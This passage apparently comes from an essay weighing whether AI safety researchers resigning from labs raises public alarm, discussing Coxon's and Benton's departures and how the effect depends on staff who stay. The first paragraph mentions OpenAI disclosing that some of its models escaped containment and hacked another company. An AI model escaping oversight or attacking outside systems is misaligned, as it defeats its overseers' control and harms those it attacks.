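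Coxon's resignation in September is the best available evidence on whether leaving raises the alarm. Within days, Altman told staff that he was willing to slow down, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported. But employees at several labs had been worried since July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another company. An Anthropic employee told the Irish Times that Coxon had said in public what they had all been saying. Something else might therefore have set off the same response a few weeks later.

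*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) shows how such a substitute could have appeared. Joe Benton had left Anthropic two weeks earlier to join the testing organisation METR. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to say more straight away. Without that resignation, there would still have been a public warning from a former Anthropic researcher, but later and perhaps with less attention.

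The response also depended on people who stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that others had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view. If those staff had all left earlier, Coxon would have had nobody inside to confirm what he said. The value of one person leaving therefore depends on how many others stay, so we can't judge Bengio's call as a whole by multiplying an estimate for one researcher by a hundred.

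Companies' records could settle part of the disagreement by showing how long safety jobs stay unfilled, whether replacements object to releases as often as their predecessors did, and whether managers act on those objections. For those who leave, we could check whether their outside work leads a company to change or delay a model, and whether anyone else was about to publish the same findings.
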